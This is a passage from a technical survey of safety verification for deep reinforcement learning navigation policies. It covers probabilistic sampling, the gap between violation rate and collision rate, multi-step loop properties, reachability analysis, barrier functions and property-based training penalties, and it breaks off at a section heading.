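Small samples are enough for some purposes. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) uses the violation measure as a penalty during training and reports an average error of 0.69% relative to ProVe with 100 samples. But if those 100 samples contain no violation, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that the unsafe share is below 3%.

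With continuous speeds, sampling can also measure how serious the violations are. The violation rate counts a step that is 1 mm too long the same as a full-speed drive at a wall. Sampling gives the actual speeds for each observation, so an engineer can calculate how far the step exceeds the free distance and report the share of samples where the excess is at least, say, 1 cm.

### Locating the safe and unsafe regions

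A percentage doesn't reveal which observations are dangerous. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, combined sampling with splitting to find out. Their method, ε-ProVe, works as follows:

1. Add an output to the network that is negative exactly when the property is violated.
2. Draw $n$ uniform samples from the current box, starting with the whole precondition.
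3. If no sample is negative, label the box safe. If all are negative, label it unsafe.
4. If the samples are mixed, split the box and repeat from step 2 for each part. Leave out boxes that reach the minimum size without a label.

For the front-beam rule with continuous speeds, the added output is the earlier $z$ with its sign reversed.

The sampling bound applies to each box. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 samples per box and allowed an unsafe share of up to 0.5%. A box above that limit has at most a $0.995^{3500}$ chance of passing, or about 1 in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance that any of them is wrongly labelled safe is below 0.1%. For one small network, they checked all 252 "safe" boxes with an exact counter. Two contained violations, covering 0.03% and 0.05% of their volume.

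They also tested three mapless navigation networks with 22 inputs and five discrete actions, on a property about not choosing an unsafe action near an obstacle:

| Network | Safe share found by ε-ProVe | Safe boxes | Time | Safe share from a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.7% | 545 | 61 s | 67.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 0.4 s | 100% |
| 3 | 53.0% | 845 | 76 s | 55.9% |

Network 1 violated the property on roughly a third of the precondition, and network 3 on nearly half. A verifier would have returned SAT for both. The formal verifier VeriNet proved that network 2 had no violations, which the samples alone couldn't do.

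ε-ProVe can return thousands of small boxes, which are hard to interpret and can exhaust the computer's memory. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, proposed RF-ProVe to get fewer and larger ones. It trains a set of decision trees on labelled samples, takes the boxes in which all samples have the desired label, and tests each with fresh samples. It skips the fresh samples if a box already contains enough old ones. That weakens the guarantee, because the sampling bound assumes that the samples played no part in choosing the box.

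The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares these methods with PREMAP, which proves every region it returns. Coverage is the share of the unsafe inputs that the returned regions contain, and error is the share of the returned volume that doesn't belong there. Each cell gives coverage, error and time:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS) | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
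| Balancing a pole on a cart | 75.5%, 0%, 32 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 75.1%, 0%, 85 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Guiding an aircraft into formation | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

An exact method found all the unsafe inputs for VCAS but took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP and RF-ProVe stop once they reach the coverage the user sets, so the times are more informative than small differences in coverage. None of the tasks uses lidar.

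The missing 10 to 25% matters if an engineer wants to use the regions while the robot runs. Corsi and colleagues suggest a shield that intervenes only in the unsafe regions. A shield using a list with 75% coverage would stay off for a quarter of the unsafe inputs. Listing the safe regions and switching the shield on everywhere else avoids this, but causes some needless interventions.

### Does a higher violation rate mean more collisions?

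Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli found a clear relationship for aircraft. They picked six collision-avoidance networks with similar rewards but very different violation rates on two properties, "never turn left if an intruder is close on the left" and its mirror image:

| Violation rate | about 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated collisions | 14.2% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

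The collision figures come from comparing each network's choices with the correct ones in a dataset of dangerous situations. They suggest that the violation rate can rank policies in such situations, but they don't measure how often an aircraft would get into one.

Corsi and colleagues' navigation policies with continuous speeds, which collided far more often near flagged inputs than in ordinary runs, allow a similar comparison. The five networks differed only in their random seed. The table adds their violation rates, which the study calls "Adversarial Rates", and a test in which four of them started near the violating inputs of the fifth:

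| Network | Violation rate | Collisions in ordinary runs | Collisions near its own violating inputs | Collisions near network 0's violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 2% | 23% | – |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1% | 19% | 1% |

The last column shows that when networks 1 to 4 started near the violating inputs of network 0, they collided about as rarely as in ordinary runs. The danger therefore came from the particular network, not simply from starting the robot in a difficult place. An engineer has to verify the network that will actually run, because counterexamples from a related network are a poor substitute.

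Earlier versions of the same network are also a poor substitute. In the grid game, Corsi and colleagues tracked one network over its last 60 training updates. The violation rate fell by more than half in one cell and rose more than twentyfold in another, although performance hardly changed.

The table gives much weaker evidence that the violation rate predicts collisions in ordinary runs. Network 2 has 3.5 times the violation rate of network 4, but their collision rates are 2% and 1%, each with a spread of about one percentage point. Four networks trained with another algorithm, TD3, show a similar pattern. Their violation rates ranged from 1.0 to 6.5%, and their collision rates near violating inputs rose in the same order, from 12 to 34%, but their collision rates in ordinary runs were all 1 or 2%.

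A violation also doesn't always lead to a collision. About four in five runs near violating inputs ended without one, since the next step can correct a bad one. The violation rate also leaves out collisions with obstacles that stand between the sensor beams.

Confusing the violation measure with a collision count can make results look better than they are. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a drop of 5.87% in the violation measure corresponds to 11,740 fewer collisions. The 11,740 figure is 5.87% of the 200,000 inputs used to compute the measure, so it represents fewer bad decisions on those inputs, not fewer crashes of a simulated robot.

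Using smaller networks may reduce the violation rate. For navigation, Corsi and colleagues measured average rates of 1.7% for networks with two layers of 32 neurons and 4.6% for networks with six layers of 256. Each average covers only four networks.

### Volume is not probability

The violation rate would equal the probability of a violation if observations were spread evenly over the precondition, but they aren't. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability density of the observations that the robot meets within the precondition. The chance that one of them leads to a violation is

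$$\int_{\Gamma}\rho(x)\,dx,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of violating inputs. The violation rate replaces $\rho$ with a constant.

The difference can be extreme. The two-input network has a violation rate of 9.4% for $d\le 0.2$, but it breaks the property every time if the target is always at distance $g=1$ and the front reading stays between 0.16 and 0.19, and never if the reading stays at or below 0.15.

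A real robot visits only a very thin part of the region. In a fixed arena with static obstacles, five numbers determine the whole observation: two for the robot's position, one for its heading, and two for the target's position. The Turtlebot's possible observations therefore form a five-dimensional surface within a nine-dimensional precondition, and without sensor noise this surface has no volume. The violation rate can therefore be tiny even if violations occur all over the surface, whereas an UNSAT answer rules out violations everywhere in the precondition, including on the surface.

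The violation rate is not an upper bound on the probability of failure, although Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli treat it as one. Their evidence is a plot for the pole-balancing task, in which the states from 10,000 episodes lie mostly away from the violating ones. The plot shows that the rate overestimated the probability of failure for that policy, but another policy could spend most of its time in its violating states. The policy's decisions determine where the robot goes, so retraining changes both the violating inputs and the chance of encountering them.

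For the navigation networks, the collision rates give a rough upper bound on how often ordinary runs come near a violating input. Network 0 collided in 2% of ordinary runs and in 23% of runs that started near its violating inputs. If coming near such an input during a run is as dangerous as starting near one, at most about 9% (2/23) of ordinary runs came near one.

The engineer can instead weight the region by the states the robot visits. They record observations during runs and, among those that satisfy the precondition, calculate the share on which the policy breaks the property. This estimates how often violations happen in that environment and ignores combinations of readings that never occur. The safety rate He et al. report for the simulated TurtleBot3 is a measure of this kind, although it checks predicted movements against a map.

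A measure weighted by visited states is no longer independent of the building. The engineer has to collect new runs whenever the furniture changes or the policy is retrained. As with the safety rate, the recordings may also miss the rare states that cause accidents.

The sampling bound becomes weaker too, because successive observations in a run are similar. A recording of 3,000 steps may come from only 33 runs of about 90 steps each. If none of those runs contains a violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than 8.7% of runs. Treating the steps as independent would wrongly give a bound of 0.1% per step.

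In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) weight the inputs by a user-specified Gaussian distribution and still obtain guaranteed bounds on the probability of safe behavior. The Gaussian makes the probability of any suitably aligned box easy to calculate. The algorithm repeatedly picks the undecided box with the highest probability, splits it near the estimated border between safe and unsafe inputs, and uses the verifier CROWN to try to prove each part safe or unsafe. The proven safe boxes give the lower bound, and the proven unsafe boxes give the upper bound. The search stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen limit.

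These bounds hold only if the stated distribution is right. A Gaussian can describe sensor noise around a single observation reasonably well, but it fits the observations from a whole run poorly because a lidar reading jumps from near to far when its beam passes the edge of an obstacle.

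## Properties and proofs that cover several steps

A policy can pass every check on a single decision and still fail to reach its target. Suppose the Turtlebot turns right, turns back left, and then gets the same sensor readings as at the start. Neither turn violates a collision property, but because the policy is deterministic and has no memory, the robot repeats the two turns forever.

With continuous speeds, a series of permitted steps can also end in a crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to brake in time. A rule that covers only the next step flags this car too late.

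A property that covers several decisions can catch both failures. To write one, the engineer has to state how the readings at each step follow from the previous step's readings and action. Otherwise the verifier's search can include sequences in which an obstacle vanishes between two steps.

### Carrying readings over to the next step

Amir and colleagues did this without a map. Their robot turns by 30°, which is also the angle between its beams, so after a right turn each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. If the seven readings from left to right were $l_1,\dots,l_7$, the next seven are $l_2,\dots,l_7,l_8$, where only $l_8$ is new. For example, a robot that reads 90, 80, 50, 40, 60, 70 and 100 cm and turns right must next read 80, 50, 40, 60, 70 and 100 cm, followed by one value that the verifier can choose.

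The query for the left-right loop contains two copies of the network, one for each decision. Let $x_i^t$ be input $i$ at step $t$, with the beams numbered 0 to 6 from left to right, the target's angle as input 7 and its distance as input 8. These equations link the two copies:

$$x_i^{t+1}=x_{i+1}^{t}\;\;(i=0,\dots,5),\qquad x_7^{t+1}=x_7^{t}\pm\tfrac{1}{12},\qquad x_8^{t+1}=x_8^{t}.$$

The sign in the middle equation depends on the direction in which the angle increases. (The first equation in the appendix by Amir and colleagues has $x_i^t$ on the left, apparently a misprint, since it would force all seven readings to be equal.) The unsafe output condition is that right has the highest score at step $t$ and left does at step $t+1$. Every reading must be at least 20 cm, so the robot always has room to move.

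If the verifier returns SAT, the left turn undoes the right turn and the robot receives its first observation again, including the leftmost reading that had dropped out of view. The same nine numbers produce the same turn, so two network calls are enough to prove an endless loop. The proof assumes that nothing around the robot moves and that the readings have no noise. In practice, a passer-by or a small sensor error might break the loop.

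The equations also make the search easier. Two separate observations would have 18 free variables, but two observations linked by the equations have only ten: eight distances, the target's angle and the target's distance.

A robot can also spin in one direction. Twelve turns of 30° make a full circle, so this query needs twelve copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total. The beams point in only twelve directions during the circle, and from the sixth turn on, the reading added by each turn repeats one from the start, so the circle has 14 free numbers instead of 108. Amir and colleagues stress that the last state must match the first, because otherwise the robot might stop spinning after one circle.

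This method works only for turns on the spot. When the robot drives forward 5 cm, the front reading falls by 5 cm, but the other beams start from a new point and may hit different surfaces. So the loop properties don't cover a robot that keeps driving around the same block of furniture.

### Loops in the 780 networks

Amir and colleagues checked the same 780 networks for all three loops. Each cell gives the number of networks with the loop, without it, and undecided:

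| Algorithm | Left-right loop | Full circle to the left | Full circle to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260, 0, 0 | 56, 77, 127 | 56, 61, 143 |
| Reinforce | 145, 115, 0 | 5, 185, 70 | 120, 97, 43 |
| PPO | 214, 45, 1 | 26, 198, 36 | 30, 198, 32 |

Queries usually took seconds for a single decision, minutes for two steps and a few hours for twelve. Amir and colleagues set a limit of 12 hours, and 9.6% of the 4,680 queries, including those about collisions, timed out. All the timeouts were twelve-step queries, and they made up about 29% of that group.

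The undecided cases make the algorithms harder to compare. Among the full-circle queries that Marabou decided, it found a loop in 44.8% for DDQN, 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO. But it left more than half of the DDQN queries undecided, so the true share for DDQN could be between 22 and 73%. For PPO it lies between 11 and 24%, so PPO probably does better than DDQN, though the ranges overlap slightly. PPO did worse than Reinforce on the left-right loop, which affected 82% of PPO's networks.

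Of the 28 networks that passed all three collision properties, 26 had at least one loop, so only two passed all six properties. An engineer who checked only for collisions could easily have picked a robot that gets stuck. Even these two networks may loop when the scores are close, because Amir and colleagues again required each turn to win by a margin (the earlier margin divided by the number of steps).

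More training doesn't reliably remove loops. Amir and colleagues counted how often a later snapshot from a training run had a full-circle loop that an earlier one didn't have. This happened 21 times for DDQN, 10 times for Reinforce and once for PPO.

### Why continuous movement breaks the construction

A reading establishes only that one line is free up to a certain point. After a turn of 17°, none of the beams points along an old line, so no reading carries over. When the robot also drives, the beams start from a new place. If the engineer left the new readings unconstrained, the verifier would return sequences in which walls appear and disappear.

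The loop also becomes harder to define. If the robot turns right by 17.2° and then left by 16.9°, it ends up 0.3° away from its first heading, so its next observation and turn are slightly different. The robot may drift like this for a hundred turns and then escape, or it may never escape. A two-step query can't distinguish these cases.

If the obstacles are static, the distance from the lidar to the nearest surface can't shrink by more than the distance the robot drives, however it moves. This inequality is linear, so a query over several steps could include it. But seven beams can miss the nearest surface, as in the example of the chair leg between two beams, so the inequality is mainly useful for robots with a dense scan.

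Another option is to give up continuous actions, as Amir and colleagues did.

### Following the robot through known surroundings

An engineer can keep speeds continuous by modeling the robot's surroundings. If the wall positions are known, the robot's position and heading determine every sensor reading. *Dynamic Log-Gaussian Process Control Barrier Function* and similar work describe a wheeled robot's movement with three equations.

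 With forward speed $v$, turning speed $\omega$ and heading $\theta$, that 2025 paper gives them as

$$\dot p_x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot p_y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=\omega .$$

In the closed loop, the robot's position and heading determine its sensor readings, the policy turns the readings into speeds, and the speeds move the robot to its next position and heading. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, then repeats the calculation from that set. If neither these sets nor the movement between steps touches a wall, no run from the starting set collides within the period covered.

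Exact sets are usually too hard to compute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, shows how to calculate larger sets that are certain to contain the exact ones, using the same kind of linear bounds as for single decisions. The excess can grow quickly from step to step. Suppose a robot at distance $d$ from a wall drives forward by $0.5\,(d-0.2)$ at each step, so that it approaches a point 20 cm from the wall. It starts between 0.8 and 1 m away. A tool that bounds the distance and the step separately soon loses track:

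| Step | True distances | Distances with separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 to 1.00 m | 0.80 to 1.00 m |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.60 m | 0.40 to 0.70 m |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.40 m | 0.15 to 0.60 m |
| 3 | 0.275 to 0.30 m | −0.05 to 0.625 m |

By the third step, the calculated set includes a collision that can't happen. A tool that keeps the next distance as the formula $0.5\,d+0.1$ gets the true values.

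A successful closed-loop proof rules out actual collisions, which a property over sensor readings can do only with extra assumptions. But the proof applies only to the modelled surroundings, so it no longer holds if someone puts a cupboard in the corridor. This is a serious restriction for mapless navigation. An UNSAT answer for a single decision avoids it because that answer holds in any building.

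### A racing car with lidar

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) applies reachability analysis to a one-tenth-scale racing car on a square track of corridors. A network receives lidar readings and outputs a steering angle of up to 15° to either side. The throttle stays constant, and the car reaches about 2.4 m/s. The car starts somewhere in a strip 20 cm wide in the middle of a corridor and drives for seven seconds, long enough to go round one corner. At ten decisions per second, the proof has to cover about 70 decisions and show that the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall.

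The lidar makes this difficult even on a known track. When a beam runs almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty in the car's heading causes a large uncertainty in the reading. For a wall 75 cm away, a beam 80° from the perpendicular measures 4.3 m, and one at 81° measures 4.8 m. Near a corner, a beam may hit either of two walls, so the tool has to follow both cases, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of beams.

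Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks with 21 lidar beams, and their tool, Verisig, verified ten of them. With 41 beams, it verified one small network except on 2 of 100 parts of the starting strip, which were still running after 24 hours. It verified neither of the two networks with 61 beams, which is still far fewer than the 1,081 on the car's scanner. To keep the sets small, the researchers had to cut the starting strip into slices 2 or 5 mm wide, and a slice took one to six hours on average, depending on the network. Only about a tenth of that time was spent on the neural network, and the rest was spent on the car's movement and the lidar model.

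They then drove each of the twelve 21-beam networks ten times in a real corridor with the same dimensions, and ten more times after covering most of the reflective surfaces:

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, normal corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified cars crashed because shiny surfaces deflected the lidar's laser beams, which made the sensor register open space. The proofs had assumed correct readings. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the lidar behaves as modelled. The runs don't fully support this, since the two networks without a proof drove just as safely in the covered corridor.

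The difficulty of the proof may be a better indicator of how safely a network runs than whether the proof succeeded. Seven networks passed with 5 mm slices, and they were safe in 52 of 70 runs in the normal corridor. The other five needed thinner slices or failed verification, and they were safe in 20 of 50. But six of the seven were trained with TD3 and all of the other five with its predecessor, DDPG, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

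### Measuring errors instead of modelling them

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) used a network to estimate the racing car's state from its lidar readings and a conventional controller to steer by that estimate. They measured the estimation errors in recorded runs and used a bound on them in the reachability analysis, so they didn't need to model the lidar.

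The bound comes from conformal prediction, which assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. Given $N$ recorded errors, a new error is no larger than the $k$-th smallest with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 99 recorded errors and $\alpha=5\%$, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The new case must come from the same source as the recorded ones, so errors recorded in a matt corridor give no guarantee for a shiny one.

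For a run of many steps, the bound must hold at every step. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide $\alpha$ among the steps. For 70 steps and $\alpha=5\%$, that takes at least 1,399 recorded runs, and with exactly 1,399, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. Geng and colleagues instead calculated separate bounds for different regions of the state space, because the lidar is less accurate in some positions than in others. This produced much smaller reachable sets than an earlier method that varied the bound over time. Their guarantee holds with a stated probability and covers a conventional controller rather than a policy that converts readings directly into speeds.

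Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, also dispense with the equations of motion. They train a second network to predict the next state, and use 1,000 recorded runs to measure how far its predictions stray over a whole run. Then they take $N$ new starting states, calculate the reachable sets from each, and count the number $|V|$ for which the sets avoid every unsafe state. The probability of staying safe for $K$ steps is at least

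$$\left(\frac{|V|}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

They used $N=2{,}000$, $\alpha=10\%$ and $\delta=5\%$. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the formula gives 82.9%, so these settings can't prove a collision risk below about 17%. The formula also assumes that 90% coverage holds for each starting state separately, while ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. Using the average guarantee would lower the best possible result to 82.6%.

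For balancing a pole on a cart, the five comparison methods gave no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. Ma and colleagues' policies had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps. On two drone tasks, some comparison methods had guarantees that lasted as long as those for Ma and colleagues' policies, but only because the comparison methods' drones had learned to stay almost in place.

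One of the tasks, a simulated car, includes lidar readings among its 72 inputs. But the method assumes that the policy observes the complete state, and Ma and colleagues name this as the most important open problem. A robot with seven beams doesn't meet the assumption, because the state includes obstacles that the beams miss.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function can turn a check of one step into a guarantee for runs of any length. It assigns a number $h$ to each state, and $h$ is negative in every unsafe state. Suppose the robot starts with $h\ge 0$ and always chooses an action that satisfies

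$$h(\text{next state})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(\text{current state}),\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1 .$$

Then $h$ can approach zero but never becomes negative. For a robot facing a wall, $h$ could be the front distance minus 17 cm. With $\gamma=0.5$, a robot 37 cm from the wall may advance by 10 cm, then 5 cm, then 2.5 cm, and never gets closer than 17 cm.

*BarrierFormer* (2026) defines $h$ on lidar observations, for a robot that doesn't know where the obstacles are. The condition must still hold for the true state behind each observation. Widely spaced beams can miss a chair leg, so $h$ can be far above zero when the robot touches it, or drop suddenly below zero when a beam first hits it. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) calculates $h$ from the smallest lidar distance and claims only a "local, instantaneous safety guarantee" for the surroundings as measured.

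Engineers can also train a network to represent the barrier function when they can't find a formula. Marzari and colleagues point out that engineers then have to verify this second network as well.

### Repairing a policy after a failed proof

If a closed-loop proof fails, the engineer needs to find out which decision to change, and it may lie several steps before the collision. ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, searches backwards:

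1. Calculate the reachable sets until some states lead to an unsafe state at the next step.
2. Look for other actions that keep the robot safe from there.
3. If there are none, go back one step and look for actions that keep it safe for one step longer. Repeat as necessary.
4. Choose one action for each affected part of the state space so that all the repairs fit together, then run the analysis again.

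The method requires known equations of motion and a policy that receives the full state. The policy must also divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use networks built from lookup tables, which meet this requirement. The networks' outputs can take only a finite number of values, so they only approximate continuous speeds.

In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five policies. The guarantee has no time limit because the analysis reached a point where every state reachable at the next step was already in the current set, so no new states could arise later. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. For a smaller range of starting distances, knowing in advance which states inevitably lead to a collision cut the average time from 163 seconds to 3.

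The method certified three policies for a docking task of more than 850 steps, taking 15 to 65 minutes for each. One policy needed no repairs, and the one that needed the most had changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In the third task, which is closest to robot navigation, a simulated car has to reach a goal area while avoiding two obstacles. The original policy had no unsafe run in 1,000 trials, but the analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the trial runs had almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the policy had a rare fault or the calculated sets were too large. Unlike a verifier's SAT answer, which comes with an input that the engineer can test, a failed reachability proof may not correspond to any real run.

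### Policies with memory

A recurrent network keeps a set of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it with every observation. The same observation can therefore lead to different actions, depending on what came before. A robot that returns to its first observation is certain to repeat its turn only if the hidden state has also returned to its first value, so the query for a loop property has to require that both return.

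Even a property about one decision now has to specify which hidden states it covers. For an observation $o$, Marzari and colleagues put the question as

$$\exists h\in\mathcal{H}^*:\; f(h,o)\in\mathcal{Y},$$

where $f$ is the policy, $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the unsafe outputs, and $\mathcal{H}^*$ contains only the hidden states that some real sequence of observations could produce. No simple formula describes $\mathcal{H}^*$, so most tools replace it with a larger set, such as a separate range for each number.

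That larger set produces false alarms. Suppose the hidden state consists of the last two front readings, each between 0.2 and 1 m, and the robot drives straight at a wall in steps of at most 5 cm. The two readings can differ by at most 5 cm, but a separate range for each reading allows any pair, so at least 88% of the pairs in the larger set can never occur. If the policy makes a mistake only when the readings are 0.3 m and then 0.9 m, the verifier returns SAT for a history that is impossible on this approach.

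*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) converts the recurrent network into a controller with a finite number of memory states. Standard tools can check this controller together with a finite model of the surroundings. However, the number of memory states can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state. A hidden state of 64 numbers has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ combinations even if each number takes only two values.

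*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, which instead runs the policy and collects the hidden states that arise. From these samples, it estimates how likely a violation is and bounds the estimate's error. This avoids most impossible histories, but an engineer who moves the robot to a different kind of building has to collect new samples, because the robot's memory will then contain different histories.

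## Training experiments that use properties as a penalty

An engineer whose policy fails verification can discard it, add a shield that corrects its actions while the robot runs, or train a better policy. Several studies have tried the last option by building properties into the reward.

The usual reward contains little information about safety. For example, *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) subtracted 100 from a simulated robot's reward for each crash. This penalty comes only after the crash, and it is the same whether the robot misjudged one gap or drives at every wall. The reward reflects the same mistake on similar observations only if the robot crashes there too. With a property, the training program can run the network on many similar observations without moving the robot and count how often it would make the mistake.

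### One update with a violation penalty

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, by Marchesini and colleagues, uses this count as a penalty $Z$. The policy learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)-Z\Big],$$

where $Z$ estimates the violation rate, the unsafe share of a precondition. After a collision, the training program does the following:

1. It finds every property whose precondition contains the current observation.
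2. It draws $m$ random observations from each of these preconditions.
3. It runs the network on them and counts how often the network chooses the forbidden action.
4. It divides the count by the total number of samples.

For step 3, the program subtracts the forbidden action's score from every score. If the forbidden action scores 3 and the others score 1 and 2, the differences are 0, −2 and −1. None is positive, so the forbidden action has the highest score and the sample counts as a violation.

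Suppose the robot has driven forward into a box, and two properties cover the situation. With 100 samples per property, the network chooses forward 60 times for one property and 90 times for the other, so the penalty is $Z=150/200=0.75$. If the step also earned 0.05 for progress, its reward becomes $0.05-0.75=-0.70$. The rewards that followed this step are lower than PPO's estimate, so PPO makes driving forward less likely for this observation. If the network later chooses forward in only 30 and 50 of the samples, the penalty for the same crash falls to 0.40.

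The samples affect only the size of the penalty. The update changes the policy's outputs for observations the robot actually had, and also for similar observations, because the same weights produce both.

This design barely penalizes rare mistakes. If the policy chooses forward on only 1% of a precondition and crashes there, the penalty is 0.01, which is small next to the reward of 1 for reaching the target. Marchesini and colleagues partly avoid this by generating an extra property at each unsafe state. This property covers a small region around the state and forbids the action the robot took. The network probably chooses that action on most of the region, so the penalty rises. If 1 of 100 samples from the large precondition and 95 of 100 from the small one are violations, the average penalty is 0.48.

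### Results with hand-written properties

Marchesini and colleagues trained a simulated Turtlebot3 with 11 lidar readings and a few discrete actions. Each of their three main properties forbids one movement (going forward, turning left or turning right) when an obstacle is close in that direction. The forward property applies when the front reading is between 0 and 0.05, while all other readings and the target can take any value. In their measurements, 0.05 was the shortest rescaled distance at which the robot could still turn away at full speed.

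To test the sampling, they compared it with ProVe on ten policies from different stages of training. With ProVe, the average violation rate was 76.53% and the calculation took 157 seconds. With 100 samples, the average was 76.00% and the calculation took 0.05 seconds. The 0.69% error mentioned earlier is the relative difference between these two averages. Individual penalties are much noisier, because one estimate from 100 independent samples has a standard error of about 4 percentage points at this violation rate. With 10,000 samples, the sampling error should be ten times smaller, but the reported error fell only to 0.47%, so part of the difference must have another cause.

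They then compared four ways of training:

- PPO without a safety signal
- PPO with a fixed penalty for each collision
- PPO with the violation penalty
- Lagrangian PPO, which tries to keep the average collision cost below a set limit

In most of these experiments, the robot could drive through obstacles. The lidar detected them and each collision produced a cost, but the episode continued, so a robot could earn more reward by taking a shortcut through an obstacle. The table shows the results in a larger arena that the policies had not seen in training, using the best policy from each training run. The last column divides the cost by the number of goals:

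| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety signal | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| Fixed penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

Training with the violation penalty gave a lower collision cost and more goals reached than training with the fixed penalty. Lagrangian PPO had almost the same collision cost as the violation penalty but reached a third as many goals.

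Formal verification of the trained policies gave a weaker result. Marchesini and colleagues added up the violation rates for the three properties. With fixed obstacles, the totals were 1.24 without a safety signal, 1.21 with the fixed penalty and 1.11 with the violation penalty. With moving obstacles, they were 1.00, 0.44 and 0.31, so most of that improvement came from having any collision penalty. The forward property's violation rate with moving obstacles fell only from 0.24 without a safety signal to 0.22 with the violation penalty. None of the average violation rates reached zero, so training with a property as a penalty didn't make the policies satisfy it.

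### CROP: properties from collisions

When Marchesini and colleagues used only their hand-written list of properties, on average fewer than one property applied to each unsafe state, so some collisions triggered no penalty. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, introduces CROP, a method that replaces the list with properties the training program builds itself.

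When the robot collides, CROP takes the observation from one step earlier and forbids the action the robot took there. The precondition is a box that covers $[x_i-\varepsilon,\,x_i]$ for each input $x_i$. The engineer sets $\varepsilon$ to a small value, and the box grows when CROP merges it with others. Extending the box only downwards makes sense for the lidar, because if driving forward caused a crash at a reading of 0.05, it will usually cause one at 0.03. For the target's distance and angle, the direction is arbitrary.

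Two boxes with the same forbidden action count as different if there is an input for which both of these are true:

- At least one box has its range inside a danger zone, which runs from 0 to 0.09 in their example.
- The two ranges are more than 0.1 apart.

Otherwise, CROP merges them by taking the lower of the two minimums and the higher of the two maximums for each input. (The printed algorithm compares a new box only with stored boxes that already contain the observation. Taken literally, it would never store a first box, so the example here applies the merging rule directly.)

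Suppose a robot with five beams crashes twice while driving forward, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05:

| Beam | First box | Second box | Merged box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.85–0.90 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.75–0.90 |
| Left | 0.55–0.60 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Front | 0–0.05 | 0.01–0.06 | 0–0.06 |
| Right | 0.65–0.70 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Far right | 0.90–0.95 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.85–0.95 |

Only the front readings lie in the danger zone, and their ranges overlap, so CROP merges the boxes. About 90% of the merged box lies outside both original boxes. The merge is reasonable here because the obstacle is close ahead throughout, but the property now covers many observations that the robot never had.

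CROP empties its store at the start of every episode because the number of boxes would otherwise grow too large. The properties therefore affect training, but the engineer has no list of them to verify afterwards.

### CROP in an unseen arena

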